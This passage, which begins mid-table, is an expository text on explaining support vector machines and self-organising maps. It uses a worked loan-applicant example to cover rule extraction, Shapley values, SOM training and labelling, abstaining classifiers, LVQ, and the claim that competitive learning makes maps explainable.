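| Two circles | RBF, *γ* = 2 | 100% | 41% |
| Checkerboard | RBF, *γ* = 1/16 | 91% | 56% |
| Checkerboard | Polynomial, degree 4 | 96% | 99% |
| Iris flowers | RBF, *γ* = 1/32 | 96% | 98% |
| Diabetes | RBF, *γ* = 1/128 | 78% | 100% |
| German credit, six features | Polynomial, degree 2 | 76% | Exact |

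The failures occurred on artificial problems, but they are informative because only two of the three features mattered in each. The SVM had reached the right answer using many complicated terms that largely cancelled one another, and the chart omitted some of them, so the rest no longer cancelled. Van Belle and colleagues recommend the smoother kernel when several settings perform equally well. That fixed the failure on the circles problem but not on a spiral-shaped one, which needed a narrow kernel for accuracy.

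Even a chart that agrees with the model can be hard to read. In a version of the German credit model with three features, the bar for loan duration suggested that longer loans made an applicant less creditworthy. Yet when the researchers extended one applicant's loan from 35 to 50 months, the creditworthiness score rose. The direct effect was −0.84 points, but the interactions of duration with account balance and loan amount added 0.73 and 0.89. The chart also needs one coloured square for each pair of features, so Bellotti and Crook's 34 features would need 561.

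### Rules extracted from the boundary

Rule extraction replaces the SVM's formula with if–then statements. In Vilone and Longo's example from tumour diagnosis, a mass is classed as benign if cell size is at most 3, bare nuclei at most 1 and normal nucleoli at most 7. Each rule describes a box in the space of features.

Methods differ in how they find the boxes. Burkart and Huber describe one called SVM+Prototypes, which clusters the cases on each side of the SVM's boundary, finds a prototype for each cluster and uses the support vectors to mark out the regions covered by the rules. Another, ALBA, relabels the training cases with the SVM's predictions, generates extra cases near the support vectors and has the SVM label those too. It then extracts rules from these data, which describe the SVM's behaviour in most detail near the boundary. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also list a method that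 treats extraction as an optimisation problem and produces boxes that do not overlap, so no more than one rule applies to each applicant.

Boxes fit an RBF boundary badly because the kernel's regions are rounded. The largest cube that fits inside a sphere fills 37% of its volume, and in ten dimensions the share is 0.4%. Covering the remainder takes many more rules, or rules that extend past the boundary and misrepresent what the SVM does. Vilone and Longo describe a method that uses ellipsoids, but its rules contain squares and products of features, such as "if *AX*₁² + *BX*₂² + *CX*₁*X*₂ + … ≤ *G*". Such a rule matches the model more closely but is hardly easier for an applicant to read than the original formula. Van Belle and colleagues add that when a feature appears in several rules, it is hard to work out how changing it would affect the decision.

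### Influential cases and exact attributions

Vilone and Longo describe a simpler method that reports only the support vectors in the predicted class that most influence a decision. For the loan applicant, the nearer defaulter would come first. A short list is reasonable with four support vectors, but with 7,803, even the largest contributions may be a very small part of the score. The chosen cases may also still be unusual or misclassified.

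Shapley values explain the score in terms of features instead of cases. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when features are added one at a time, over all possible orders. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so most software approximates the values. In *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) found a faster way to calculate them exactly for RBF models whose features are all either present or absent. In these models, the kernel depends only on how many features differ between two cases, so all the shared features have the same effect, and so do all the differing ones.

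In their small example, two cases share two features and differ in two. Each shared feature contributes 0.25 to the kernel value and each differing one contributes −0.066, for a total of 0.368. Multiplying each feature's contribution by *αy* and summing over the support vectors gives an exact attribution for the whole decision. The time this takes grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature.

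Mastropietro and colleagues tested the method on an SVM that identified chemical compounds likely to bind to a particular receptor, with 93% accuracy. The exact Shapley values had a median correlation of only 0.12 with those from KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation. They took this as evidence that the approximation fails for RBF models, but the two methods also define a missing feature differently. The exact method leaves it out of the distance and sets the kernel to zero when no features remain, while KernelSHAP replaces it with values from other training cases. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the difference in definition, and the experiment does not separate this from approximation error.

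The attributions also explained predictions for active compounds much better than those for inactive ones. The features present in active compounds strongly supported the prediction. Those present in inactive compounds slightly favoured the wrong class, and the SVM predicted correctly because its starting value was strongly negative. An exact attribution can thus show that no feature of the case accounts for the decision. According to *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, exact calculation for SVMs currently requires binary features and one of two kernels, so it would not work directly on the lender's continuous values.

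### Displaying an SVM on a self-organising map

Hamel used a SOM, which places similar cases near each other on a flat grid, to give an overview of an SVM. The map learns from the features alone. Hamel then marked the support vectors on it and drew the decision boundary between them by hand. In the same year, Wu, Chow and Huang combined the two models so that users could see whether a machine was normal or faulty (*Visualization of induction machine fault detection using self-organizing map*, 2006).

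On breast cancer data with 30 features, Hamel's map showed malignant and benign cases in separate areas, with a fairly smooth line between them and most of the support vectors along it. The map worked less well on leukaemia data with about 7,000 gene measurements, because some support vectors that helped fix the boundary in the full space appeared very far from the line. After Hamel cut the data to five genes and retrained both models, most of the support vectors appeared close to the line. On cervical smear data, two support vectors from opposite classes were placed on the same node, so no line could separate them.

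The maps give an impression of how entangled the classes are, but they are weak evidence about the SVM's actual boundary. Even in the small artificial example, where the true boundary is a flat plane, the map shows it as a curved line. All the examples use linear or polynomial kernels, so they do not show how the display would work for the RBF models that most need explaining.

### Are deep networks kernel machines too?

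Domingos (2020) argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that deep networks and SVMs are much more alike than they seem. If so, a network's decision, like an SVM's, would be a weighted sum of similarities to past cases, and Domingos expected this to make networks considerably more interpretable.

The lender's eleven-number network shows where the idea comes from. In that example a positive score meant a loan, and one training update on a past applicant who had repaid raised the current applicant's score from −0.20 to −0.06. The increase of 0.14 is approximately the learning rate (0.01) times the past applicant's error signal (2.4) times the similarity between the two applicants (5.85). Each applicant's score changes at some rate with each of the eleven stored numbers, and the similarity is the sum of the products of the two applicants' matching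 rates. A different applicant, with 0.90 for years in work, 0.10 for debt and 0.70 for savings, has a similarity of 3.94 to the same past applicant, so the update raises that score by about 0.09.

Every update can be broken down in this way. Domingos proved that when the learning rate is vanishingly small, the final score is

*f*(**x**) = *a*₁*K*(**x**₁, **x**) + *a*₂*K*(**x**₂, **x**) + … + *b*

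where *K*, the path kernel, adds up the similarity over the whole course of training. Each *a* is an average of a past case's error signals, and *b* is the untrained network's score. The proof covers training on all the cases at once, and Domingos extends it to the usual practice of training on small batches. How well the approximation holds at larger learning rates remained an open question in the paper.

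The formula looks like an SVM's, but its coefficients *a* and *b* change from one applicant to the next, as Domingos acknowledges. In an SVM, each past case has one *α*, which applies to every applicant. This difference matters for explanation, and it makes the resemblance to an SVM weaker than the title suggests, since almost any function fits a formula whose coefficients can change with the input. Domingos notes that the coefficients can be made constant by moving the error signals into the kernel, but the kernel is then no longer symmetric, so applicant A's similarity to applicant B can differ from B's similarity to A.

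The path kernel is also harder to interpret than an RBF kernel, because calculating it requires the network's weights throughout training, whereas the distance between two loan applicants can be calculated from their records alone. The path kernel can also treat cases as similar when they look nothing alike. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which are close together by this measure however far apart they lie. This may help a network predict well, but a rejected applicant shown the most similar past cases might see no resemblance to any of them.

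## How does a self-organising map learn, and how does it classify?

A self-organising map also classifies a loan applicant by similarity, but only the nearest prototype determines the class. Training sets the prototypes, and the basic algorithm does this without using any record of who repaid.

### Training on one applicant at a time

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the SOM in the early 1980s, partly as a model of how areas of the brain become specialised. The developer chooses a grid of nodes, usually a flat rectangular or hexagonal one. Each node has a fixed place on the grid and a prototype **w**, with one value for each feature. A 10 × 10 map for the lender would therefore store 300 numbers. The prototypes can start at random values or, for faster training, spread evenly over the plane in which the data vary most.

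Training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a past applicant **x**.
2. Find the best-matching unit, the node whose prototype is closest to **x**.
3. Give every node a neighbourhood value *h*, which is 1 at the best-matching unit and falls with distance from it on the grid.
4. Move every prototype towards **x** by the rule

new **w** = **w** + *ηh*(**x** − **w**)

Here *η* is the learning rate. A common choice for the neighbourhood is *h* = exp(−*ρ*²/2*σ*²), where *ρ* is the distance on the grid and *σ* is the radius.

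Suppose one training case is the applicant with 0.50 for years in work, 0.80 for debt and 0.30 for savings. Nodes A and B are next to each other on the grid, the learning rate is 0.5, and *h* is 0.5 for B.

| Node | Prototype before | Squared distance | Step *ηh* | Prototype after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.60, 0.50) | 0.12 | 0.50 | (0.40, 0.70, 0.40) |
| B | (0.70, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.24 | 0.25 | (0.65, 0.50, 0.15) |

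Node A wins and moves halfway to the applicant. B moves a quarter of the way because it sits beside A on the grid, whether or not it resembles the applicant. Neighbouring nodes keep receiving similar updates, so their prototypes become similar, and this orders the map. Kohonen and Honkela (2007) point out in *Kohonen network* that if only the winner moved, the algorithm would reduce to vector quantisation, an older method whose prototypes have no spatial order.

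The radius shrinks during training. With *σ* = 5, a node five steps from the winner has an *h* of 0.61, so early updates move much of a 10 × 10 grid together. With *σ* = 0.5, an adjacent node has an *h* of only 0.14, and the prototypes adjust to local detail. Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, advises starting at about half the grid's diameter, shrinking the radius over roughly 1,000 steps, and then allowing about ten times as many steps for fine adjustment. The radius should stay above half a grid step, because at zero the process can no longer order the map.

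Software and users do not always follow this advice. *torchsom* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with a linear schedule that lowers the radius to 1 and the learning rate to zero. In the version given in *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025), both fall exponentially to 37% of their starting values. In *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources*, Scaudo, D'Abrusco and colleagues (2026) started with a radius of only 4 on a 40 × 40 map and stopped after a million updates, when further training brought almost no improvement.

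### Training on all applicants at once

For practical work, Kohonen recommends only the batch version, which needs no learning rate and converges about ten times faster. It assigns every past applicant to the nearest prototype, then recalculates all the prototypes together:

**w**ᵢ = (sum over *j* of *n*ⱼ*h*ⱼᵢ**x̄**ⱼ) / (sum over *j* of *n*ⱼ*h*ⱼᵢ)

Node *j* has *n*ⱼ applicants, whose average is **x̄**ⱼ. The two steps repeat until the prototypes stop changing, usually after a few to a few dozen rounds.

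Under this formula, a prototype is a weighted average of the cases on its own node and those on neighbouring nodes. Suppose 30 applicants with an average debt of 0.70 are on node A, and 10 with an average of 0.40 are on node B. If *h* between the nodes is 0.5, B's new value for debt is (10 × 0.40 + 15 × 0.70)/25 = 0.58. A reader who took B's prototype as typical of B's own applicants would overestimate their debt by 45%. If the radius shrank to half a grid step and the applicants stayed on the same nodes, the value would still be 0.49. A node with no applicants gets its prototype entirely from its neighbours and may describe a kind of applicant who does not exist.

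### What training leaves out

Neither version of the update uses labels, so the map learns how applicants are distributed, which may have little to do with who defaults. If the lender added each applicant's month of birth on the same 0-to-1 scale, it could shape the map as much as debt does. Recording debt from 0 to 100 while the other features stay between 0 and 1 would multiply its squared differences by 10,000, and the map would sort applicants almost entirely by debt. Kohonen and Honkela know of no simple rule for scaling features of different kinds, but they say that giving them equal variances often works.

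The outcome of the basic algorithm is hard to predict. Kohonen writes that nobody has derived the original SOM rule from a quantity to be minimised, like the loss of a deep network, although slightly modified versions do have such a quantity. Proofs that the map reaches an ordered state cover only some simple cases, and Kohonen and Honkela wrote in 2007 that mathematicians had fully analysed only the one-dimensional map. The SOM therefore does worse than the SVM on Lipton's test of algorithmic transparency.

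Random starting values can also lead to different maps of the same data. Kohonen and Honkela suggest trying several dozen sets of starting values and keeping the map whose prototypes lie closest to the data on average. A batch map that starts from the plane of greatest variation has no random element, so the same data and settings always give the same map, though it may not be the best one available.

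### Putting labels on the nodes

To turn the map into a classifier, the lender goes back to the records of who repaid. If there are plenty of records, the lender labels each node with the majority class of the past applicants who land on it. If nine defaulters and three repayers landed on node A, the lender would label it "refuse" and refuse any new applicant whose best-matching unit is A. If the classes tie, Kohonen suggests a vote over a larger neighbourhood of nodes.

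If the records are sparse, many nodes will be tied or empty. Kohonen's alternative is to label each node by a vote among the *k* past applicants closest to its prototype, raising *k* until any tie breaks. *k* is typically between about six and a hundred. *Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploratory Data Analysis and Data Mining* (Van Heerden, 2017) compares several labelling techniques, including some that label a whole cluster of nodes at once.

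A majority label hides how mixed a node is. A node with seven defaulters and five repayers gets the same label as one with twelve defaulters, so the lender would refuse everyone who lands on the first node even though 42% of its past applicants repaid. A finer grid may separate the two groups, but it leaves fewer cases to vote on each node's label. Kohonen's very rough guide for reliable counts is 50 cases per node, or 5,000 applicants for a 10 × 10 map. Letting the nearest cases vote also labels empty nodes, but those cases may be far away.

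### Refusing to answer

Some classifiers abstain when the evidence on a node is weak. ROSOM, for example, labels nodes by majority vote but marks some "reject" according to a threshold, as Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues (2023) describe in *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map*.

Scaudo and colleagues built a more elaborate version for X-ray sources observed by the Chandra space telescope. It sorts detections into four classes: young stars, other stars, binary systems and active galactic nuclei. For each node, the classifier pools the training labels on that node and its neighbours, giving more weight to rare classes and to neighbours with similar prototypes. It then converts the totals into a share for each class. It abstains if there are too few labels within four steps on the grid, if the largest share is below 0.20, or if the lead over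 the runner-up is below 0.30.

The 0.20 threshold has no effect, because the largest of four shares that add up to 1 is always at least 0.25. The required lead is much stricter, because meeting it requires a largest share of at least 0.475. The classifier therefore abstains when the lead is too small or there are too few labels. It gave no answer for 47% of 11,712 unlabelled detections, and it was right in 74% of the test cases it answered.

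All detections that land on the same node get the same answer, so abstention is in effect an extra label for nodes. It catches cases on nodes where known classes overlap, but may miss a case unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the lender's records contain nobody with both high debt and high savings. The first such applicant would still have a nearest prototype, perhaps on a node where every past applicant defaulted, and would get a confident refusal. A limit on the distance to the winning prototype would catch some of these cases.

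Creux and colleagues designed A3SOM to deal with both problems. It passes the distances between a case and all the prototypes to ordinary network layers, rather than measuring the purity of nodes. These layers produce a separate score between 0 and 1 for each class. The scores need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low for an unfamiliar case. A3SOM abstains under one rule if the highest score is too low, and under another if the two highest are too close. Each class has its own thresholds. On artificial data, catching 90% of the errors with the first rule meant rejecting just over 60% of cases with a single threshold, but about 20% with separate thresholds.

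In another test, the researchers removed all the labels of one class from the training data. A3SOM abstained on new cases from that class, and they appeared together in one corner of the map. But the rule for unfamiliar cases also rejected some that lay between known classes, so a rejection does not reliably distinguish a new class from an ambiguous case. Because the network layers determine when A3SOM abstains, the map can show where the rejected cases lie but not why they were rejected.

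### Flat borders between prototypes

A labelled SOM is a nearest-prototype classifier, the general type that Biehl, Hammer and Villmann (2017) define in *Prototype-based Models for the Supervised Learning of Classification Schemes*. The border between any two prototypes **a** and **b** is flat, as a little algebra shows. Subtracting the squared distance to **b** from the squared distance to **a** gives

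‖**x** − **a**‖² − ‖**x** − **b**‖² = 2(**b** − **a**) · **x** + ‖**a**‖² − ‖**b**‖²

The squares of the applicant's own values cancel, leaving a linear rule. If the lender's map had only nodes A and B after the update above, with A labelled "refuse" and B labelled "grant", the rule would be

score = 0.5 × years in work − 0.4 × debt − 0.5 × savings + 0.115

The applicant scores −0.105, and the lender refuses the loan. But savings have a negative weight, so the same applicant with no savings would score +0.045 and get the loan. This absurd result occurs because A's prototype happens to have more savings than B's, and the border depends on every difference between the two prototypes, relevant or not. A larger map could correct the error by placing another "refuse" node among applicants with high debt and few savings, if the records contain enough of them.

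With more nodes, the decision boundary consists of flat pieces, each halfway between two prototypes with different labels. A 10 × 10 map has at most 100 regions, far fewer than even a modest ReLU network can have. For Bellotti and Crook's 34 features, comparing a customer with 100 prototypes by hand would take about fourteen hours, against 45 days for a decision by their large RBF SVM. The map would still take far too long to count as simulatable in Lipton's sense.

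Once the nodes have labels, their positions on the grid don't affect the decision. Shuffling the nodes would ruin the map as a picture, but each applicant's classification would stay the same.

### Using labels during training

Learning vector quantisation (LVQ), also Kohonen's invention, uses labels to place the prototypes. In the simplest version, LVQ1, each prototype has a class from the start and only the winner moves. It moves towards a training case of its own class and away from a case of another:

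new **w** = **w** ± *η*(**x** − **w**)

Suppose node A starts at (0.30, 0.60, 0.50) with the label "grant", but the applicant defaulted. With a learning rate of 0.05, A moves away from the applicant to (0.29, 0.59, 0.51), which makes it slightly less likely to be the closest match for similar applicants.

The software manual *LVQ_PAK* (Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues, 1992) describes two refinements. LVQ2.1 updates the two nearest prototypes together if one has the right class, the other has the wrong class and the case lies near the border between them. At the narrower recommended setting, a case counts as near the border if the smaller distance is more than two thirds of the larger. The applicant's distances to the original A and B, 0.35 and 0.49, meet that test. LVQ2.1 can push prototypes out of place if it runs too long, so LVQ3 adds small corrections that keep them near their class. According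 to the manual, all three versions reach almost the same accuracy.

LVQ has no neighbourhood function, so it does not produce an ordered map. The manual also says that LVQ prototypes are meant to define the borders between classes, not to approximate how the cases are distributed. An LVQ prototype may therefore be less typical of its class than one placed at the centre of a group, which is a drawback if the lender wants to show it to an applicant as an example.

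Later versions train the prototypes by gradient descent, as in a deep network. Biehl and colleagues describe generalised LVQ, which compares the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the right class, *d*₊, with that to the nearest one of a wrong class, *d*₋:

*e* = (*d*₊ − *d*₋)/(*d*₊ + *d*₋)

If A is right and B wrong, the applicant's value is (0.12 − 0.24)/0.36 = −0.33, and a negative value means a correct classification. Training lowers the total of these values over all cases. It can also learn a weight for each feature in the distance, so the lender's model could learn to ignore month of birth. A fuller version also learns weights for pairs of features. The borders stay flat as long as all the prototypes share the same weights.

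Counterpropagation keeps the grid and gives each node a second set of values, one per class. The winner depends only on the features, and the same neighbourhood rule then moves the class values towards the label. If node A's values are 0.4 for "refuse" and 0.6 for "grant", training on a defaulter with a step of 0.5 changes them to 0.7 and 0.3. The class values record how mixed the node is, but the labels don't affect the prototypes. Other supervised SOMs include the label among the features during training, so it does affect the prototypes.

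### Maps that grow

The developer of an ordinary SOM has to choose its size by trial and error. A growing map typically starts with four nodes and adds more at its edge where the existing prototypes fit the data badly. Some versions also use labels, and one method in Creux and colleagues' comparison can insert a node in response to a labelled case. Creux and colleagues note that extra nodes can match the real groups better but deform the map and make it harder to read. Kohonen objects that the growth rules and the shapes they produce are partly arbitrary.

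A hierarchical map gives a node its own smaller map, trained only on the cases assigned to that node. The variants compare as follows for three features and two classes.

| Model | When labels enter | Numbers stored, apart from fixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 SOM | After training | 300 |
| LVQ with 100 prototypes | During training | 300 |
| LVQ with learned feature weights | During training | 303, or 309 with pairs of features |
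| 10 × 10 counterpropagation map | During training, for the class values only | 500 |
| Growing map | Usually after training | 3 per node, with the total unknown in advance |
| 4 × 4 map with a 4 × 4 map under every node | After training | 816 |

The hierarchical map has 272 prototypes, but a decision needs only 32 comparisons, 16 at each level. The top level selects one smaller map for the applicant, so the search can miss a closer prototype in another.

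## What explanations does a trained map give, and are they built in?

A labelled map stores a prototype and a class for each node. A reader can get some explanations directly from these values. Others need a further calculation, and its result may not match how the map assigns a class.

### What each display shows

The applicant has 0.50 for years in work, 0.80 for debt and 0.30 for savings. Suppose the best-matching unit has the prototype (0.50, 0.70, 0.10) and the label "refuse", and the nearest prototype labelled "grant" is (0.50, 0.30, 0.40). The winning prototype is the simplest local explanation. The lender can tell the applicant that the closest stored profile has the same time in work, slightly less debt and much lower savings, and that most past applicants who matched it defaulted. This accurately describes how the applicant got the label, but it doesn't show which of the three features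 made the difference.

Most other displays colour the whole grid. Vienna University of Technology's *SOM Visualisations available in the Java SOMToolbox* lists more than a dozen displays. Four of them show most of what a lender would want to see.

| Display | What it shows | Question it answers | Uses labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-matrix | Distance between each prototype and its neighbours on the grid | Where does one group of similar profiles end and another begin? | No |
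| Component plane | The prototypes' values for one feature | Where on the map is debt high? | No |
| Hit map | Number of past applicants who land on each node | How many cases lie behind this part of the map? | No |
| Label map | Class of each node | Which parts of the map lead to refusal? | Yes |

The two prototypes above are 0.50 apart. If they are adjacent on the grid, a U-matrix that draws each gap separately will have a high ridge between them. Another common version shows only each node's average distance to its neighbours, which lowers the ridge. For example, if the "refuse" node's other three neighbours are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 away, its average is 0.20.

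A ridge marks a difference between profiles, but not necessarily between classes. In 2023, Ables and colleagues trained a growing map on CIC-IDS-2017, a benchmark of simulated network traffic and attacks. They saw four to six clusters on the U-matrix, but almost the whole label map was benign, with small malicious patches mixed in. Readers also have to check the colour key. In their 2022 paper, Ables and colleagues describe dark colours as marking distant neighbours in the text but close ones in a caption.

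A component plane shows where a feature's value is high, which is easy to mistake for where the feature matters. Vienna University of Technology makes this mistake when it describes the planes as a guide to where an attribute "has high influence". If every prototype had a value of 0.95 for years in work, the whole plane would be bright, but the feature would affect no decision.

Two maps of the same benchmark, NSL-KDD, can lead a reader to different conclusions. On the 2022 map, high values for "destination bytes", the amount of data sent back to the source of a connection, lay in the malicious area. Ables and colleagues suggested that a record with high values for this and two related features was probably malicious. On the 2023 growing map, the cluster with high destination bytes was benign. Both maps may be accurate, since heavy traffic can be harmless or harmful depending on the other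 features, but an analyst who saw only one could easily infer the wrong general rule.

### Scores for whole features

A lender with 34 features would have 34 component planes to compare, so researchers also reduce the map to one number per feature. Chushig-Muzo, Rodríguez de Cara and colleagues (2026), in *TabSOM*, a method that uses a map to turn tables into images for a deep network, propose a class-separation score:

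importance of feature *j* = | Σ *A*₁(*n*)*w*ⱼ(*n*) − Σ *A*₀(*n*)*w*ⱼ(*n*) |

Both sums run over the nodes *n*. Here *w*ⱼ(*n*) is the prototype's value for the feature, *A*₁(*n*) is the share of one class's training cases that map to the node, and *A*₀(*n*) is the same share for the other class.

Suppose the lender's map had only the two nodes above, and 80% of past defaulters but 30% of repayers land on the "refuse" node. For debt, the defaulters' average is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62 and the repayers' is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.42, so debt's score is the difference, 0.20. By the same calculation, savings scores 0.15, and years in work scores zero because both prototypes have the same value for it.

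Each sum averages the value stored at each case's winning node over all the cases in one class. If the prototypes fit the data well, this will be close to the class's ordinary average for the feature, which the lender could calculate without a map. The score also misses any pattern that leaves the averages equal. If half the defaulters had 0.10 for years in work and half had 0.90, while all the repayers had 0.50, the feature would separate the classes perfectly but score about zero.

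Chushig-Muzo and colleagues compared their map's score with three established measures of feature importance on diabetes data with 768 cases and eight features. Two came from tree-based models, a random forest and XGBoost, and the third was SHAP applied to the random forest. All four ranked glucose first. The map's score ranked age second, at 54% of the value for glucose, while the other three ranked it lower. The agreement suggests that the score picks out features related to diabetes. The formula uses the true classes of the training cases and no predictions, so the agreement is not evidence that the score is faithful to a classifier.

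The global score in the intrusion-detection papers is even less closely tied to the decision. Ables and colleagues rank features by a "Bayesian probability of significance", which rises with a feature's variance. They reason that features that vary more have more influence on the clusters. The ranking applies equally to the three types of map they tested, so it cannot show how the maps differ. It also doesn't use the labels. A lender who included month of birth, spread evenly from 0 to 1, would probably find it ranked near the top.

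### The argument from competitive learning

In 2023, Ables and colleagues argued that SOMs are explainable because of how they learn. Deep networks use error-based learning, in which training minimises a loss, generally by gradient descent. SOMs, k-means clustering and some mixture models use competitive learning, in which nodes compete to represent each case and the winner moves towards it.

Ables and colleagues argue that competitive models are innately explainable and error-based models are not, because of what each stores. A neuron in a deep network holds weights adjusted only to reduce the loss, whereas a node in a competitive model holds a vector that resembles the data. Analysts can therefore get pictures and statistics directly from a competitive model. A deep network needs a separate explainer such as LIME or SHAP, which in the paper's words amounts to "using a black box to explain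 a black box" and takes extra computing time.

Lane, Trawick and colleagues (2026) claim in *parHSOM* that hierarchies of maps inherit the explainability of a single map. Their experiments measured accuracy, error rates and speed, but did not test this claim.

The observation about prototypes is correct. A value of 0.70 for debt in a prototype means a debt of 0.70, while a weight deep inside a network can't be read this way. But the inference from this observation to the training rule is weak.

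### Training rule, prototypes or size?

In the examples Ables and colleagues give, error-based learning is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a model a black box. Logistic regression is fitted by minimising binary cross-entropy, which they give as an example of a loss in error-based learning, yet they list regression-based models as white boxes. They also list the isolation forest as a black box, although it builds its trees from random splits and minimises no loss.

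Generalised LVQ is a closer comparison, because it has prototypes like a SOM's but trains them by gradient descent. In *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Nova and Estévez (2015) call the LVQ family particularly intuitive, but describe multilayer networks and SVMs as black boxes. *Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization* (2024) also presents a gradient-trained member of the family as explainable AI.

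One training step shows how similar the two kinds of learning can be. If the applicant was a past defaulter, the "refuse" prototype, at a squared distance of 0.05, is the right one, and the "grant" prototype, at 0.26, is the wrong one. The gradient pulls the right prototype towards the applicant and pushes the wrong one away, so the nodes compete, and the loss determines how far they move. For each unit of distance, the pull is 5.2 times as strong as the push, which is the ratio of 0.26 to 0.05.

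K-means, one of the competitive methods, also minimises a loss, the total squared distance between the cases and their nearest centres. The SOM is a better example of the supposed divide, because its standard rule has no such loss. But the difference is small in practice. *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) describes a variant that does have one:

loss = average over cases of minₖ Σⱼ *h*ₖⱼ‖**x** − **w**ⱼ‖²

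Here *h*ₖⱼ is the neighbourhood value between nodes *k* and *j*. The variant moves the prototypes by the same formula as an ordinary SOM, but chooses the winner by adding up the distances to a node's neighbours as well as to the node itself. Once the radius is small, the two methods choose the same winner. The two maps are nearly identical, so it would be odd to call one innately explainable and the other a black box.

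The training history also doesn't affect the decision rule. If one developer obtained 100 labelled prototypes by competition and another obtained the same 100 by gradient descent, the two maps would give the same answers and the same displays. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) rewrite a trained k-means model as a neural network with the same output. The first layer holds one linear formula for each rival prototype, and the second takes the smallest result. The same method works for a labelled map, so it too can be written as a neural network.

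Prototypes help explain a model only if they are expressed in the original features. A Gaussian kernel lets k-means follow curved clusters, but the cluster centres then lie in a space with no explicit coordinates. Nova and Estévez describe the same problem in kernel versions of LVQ, which define each prototype only as a weighted combination of transformed training cases. The lender could not read a value for debt from such a prototype.

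Readable entries are not enough if there are too many to read. The largest model that Ables and colleagues trained on CIC-IDS-2017 was a hierarchy of 16,894 maps, each with at least four nodes. With about 80 features per node, it stored more than five million numbers, as many as a sizeable deep network. An analyst who spent one minute on a single picture of each map would need about 35 eight-hour days. A full set of component planes, one per feature for each map, would contain about 1.35 million pictures.

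Ables and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can contain more maps than anyone has time to understand. They pruned this one to 119 maps, which lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A single decision is easier to follow than the whole hierarchy, because a case passes through only one map at each level, so as a hierarchy grows, the global explanation is lost first.

The number of features also matters. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) call it overly simplistic to treat nearest-neighbour models as self-explanatory, because the neighbours may be too complicated to interpret. One example is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 4. Showing its nearest neighbour, another 4, does not reveal that changing just 13 pixels in the original image would make the model classify it as a 9.

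| Model | Training | Stored numbers refer to original features? | Size | Can a person read the whole model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with three features | Error-based | Yes, as weights | 4 numbers | Yes |
| Generalised LVQ with two prototypes and three features | Error-based | Yes, as prototypes | 6 numbers | Yes |
| 18 × 18 SOM with seven features | Competitive | Yes, as prototypes | 2,268 numbers | In outline, through displays |
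| K-means with a Gaussian kernel | Competitive | No | Grows with the training data | No |
| Hierarchy of 16,894 maps | Competitive | Yes, as prototypes | Over 5 million numbers | No |
| Large deep network | Error-based | Not beyond the first layer | Often millions of numbers | No |

Readable models store a few numbers that refer to the original features and combine them by a simple rule, such as adding them up or finding the closest match. These properties, rather than the training rule, distinguish them from other models. Prototypes and weights can both provide these properties.

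Competition may still make the prototypes more typical. Each SOM prototype is an average of real cases, so its debt value can't be higher than the highest debt in the records. Generalised LVQ pushes prototypes away from cases of the wrong class, so it could move one outside the range of the data. This matters to a lender who wants to show an applicant a realistic profile. However, the prototypes of empty SOM nodes can also be unrealistic.

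### Closeness to the winning prototype

The winning prototype leaves open which features mattered, so Ables and colleagues add a local score for each feature. It starts from *X*, the distance between the case's value and the winning prototype's value:

*S* = 1 − (*X* − *X*min)/(*X*max − *X*min)

The closest feature gets a score of 1 and the farthest gets 0. The 2022 version of the method used the distances themselves, so a lower value meant a more important feature. In both versions, Ables and colleagues took closeness to mean that a feature had contributed a lot to the prediction.

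A node wins by having the smallest total distance. A close feature helps to keep that total small, so the reasoning is understandable, but a feature that is equally close to a rival prototype gives neither node an advantage, as with the loan applicant.

| Feature | Applicant | "Refuse" prototype | "Grant" prototype | Closeness score | Difference in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in work | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
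| Debt | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Savings | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.03 |

The last column gives, for each feature, the squared distance to the "grant" prototype minus the squared distance to the "refuse" prototype. Positive values favour refusal. The column adds up to 0.21, which is the margin by which the "refuse" prototype wins. Debt determines the outcome, savings count slightly in the applicant's favour, and years in work contribute nothing.

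Years in work has the highest closeness score, but the applicant could change it to any number and still be refused, because both distances would grow by the same amount. Savings have the lowest score, but raising them above 0.65 would get the loan approved. A lender who sent the applicant the closeness ranking would therefore be giving a false reason for the refusal.

The score would also be the same if the "grant" prototype were (0.10, 0.70, 0.10). Years in work would then be the only difference between the two prototypes and would decide the case. The score uses only the winner, so it can be the same whether a feature decides the case or has no effect on it.

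Rescaling adds another problem because it hides how large the distances are. Distances of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 would get the same scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 as distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A feature that hardly varies across the map will also be close to the winner for almost every case. This may partly explain why eight of the 17 features scored 1 or nearly 1 in one malicious record from CIC-IDS-2017.

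The counterexample proves that the score can be unfaithful, but not that it usually is. Ables and colleagues illustrate the score with individual records but do not report whether changing the top-ranked features changes the prediction. The score measures resemblance, so it can help an analyst see in what ways a new attack looks like a stored profile. It is a post-hoc explanation because it is calculated separately from the comparison that determined the class.

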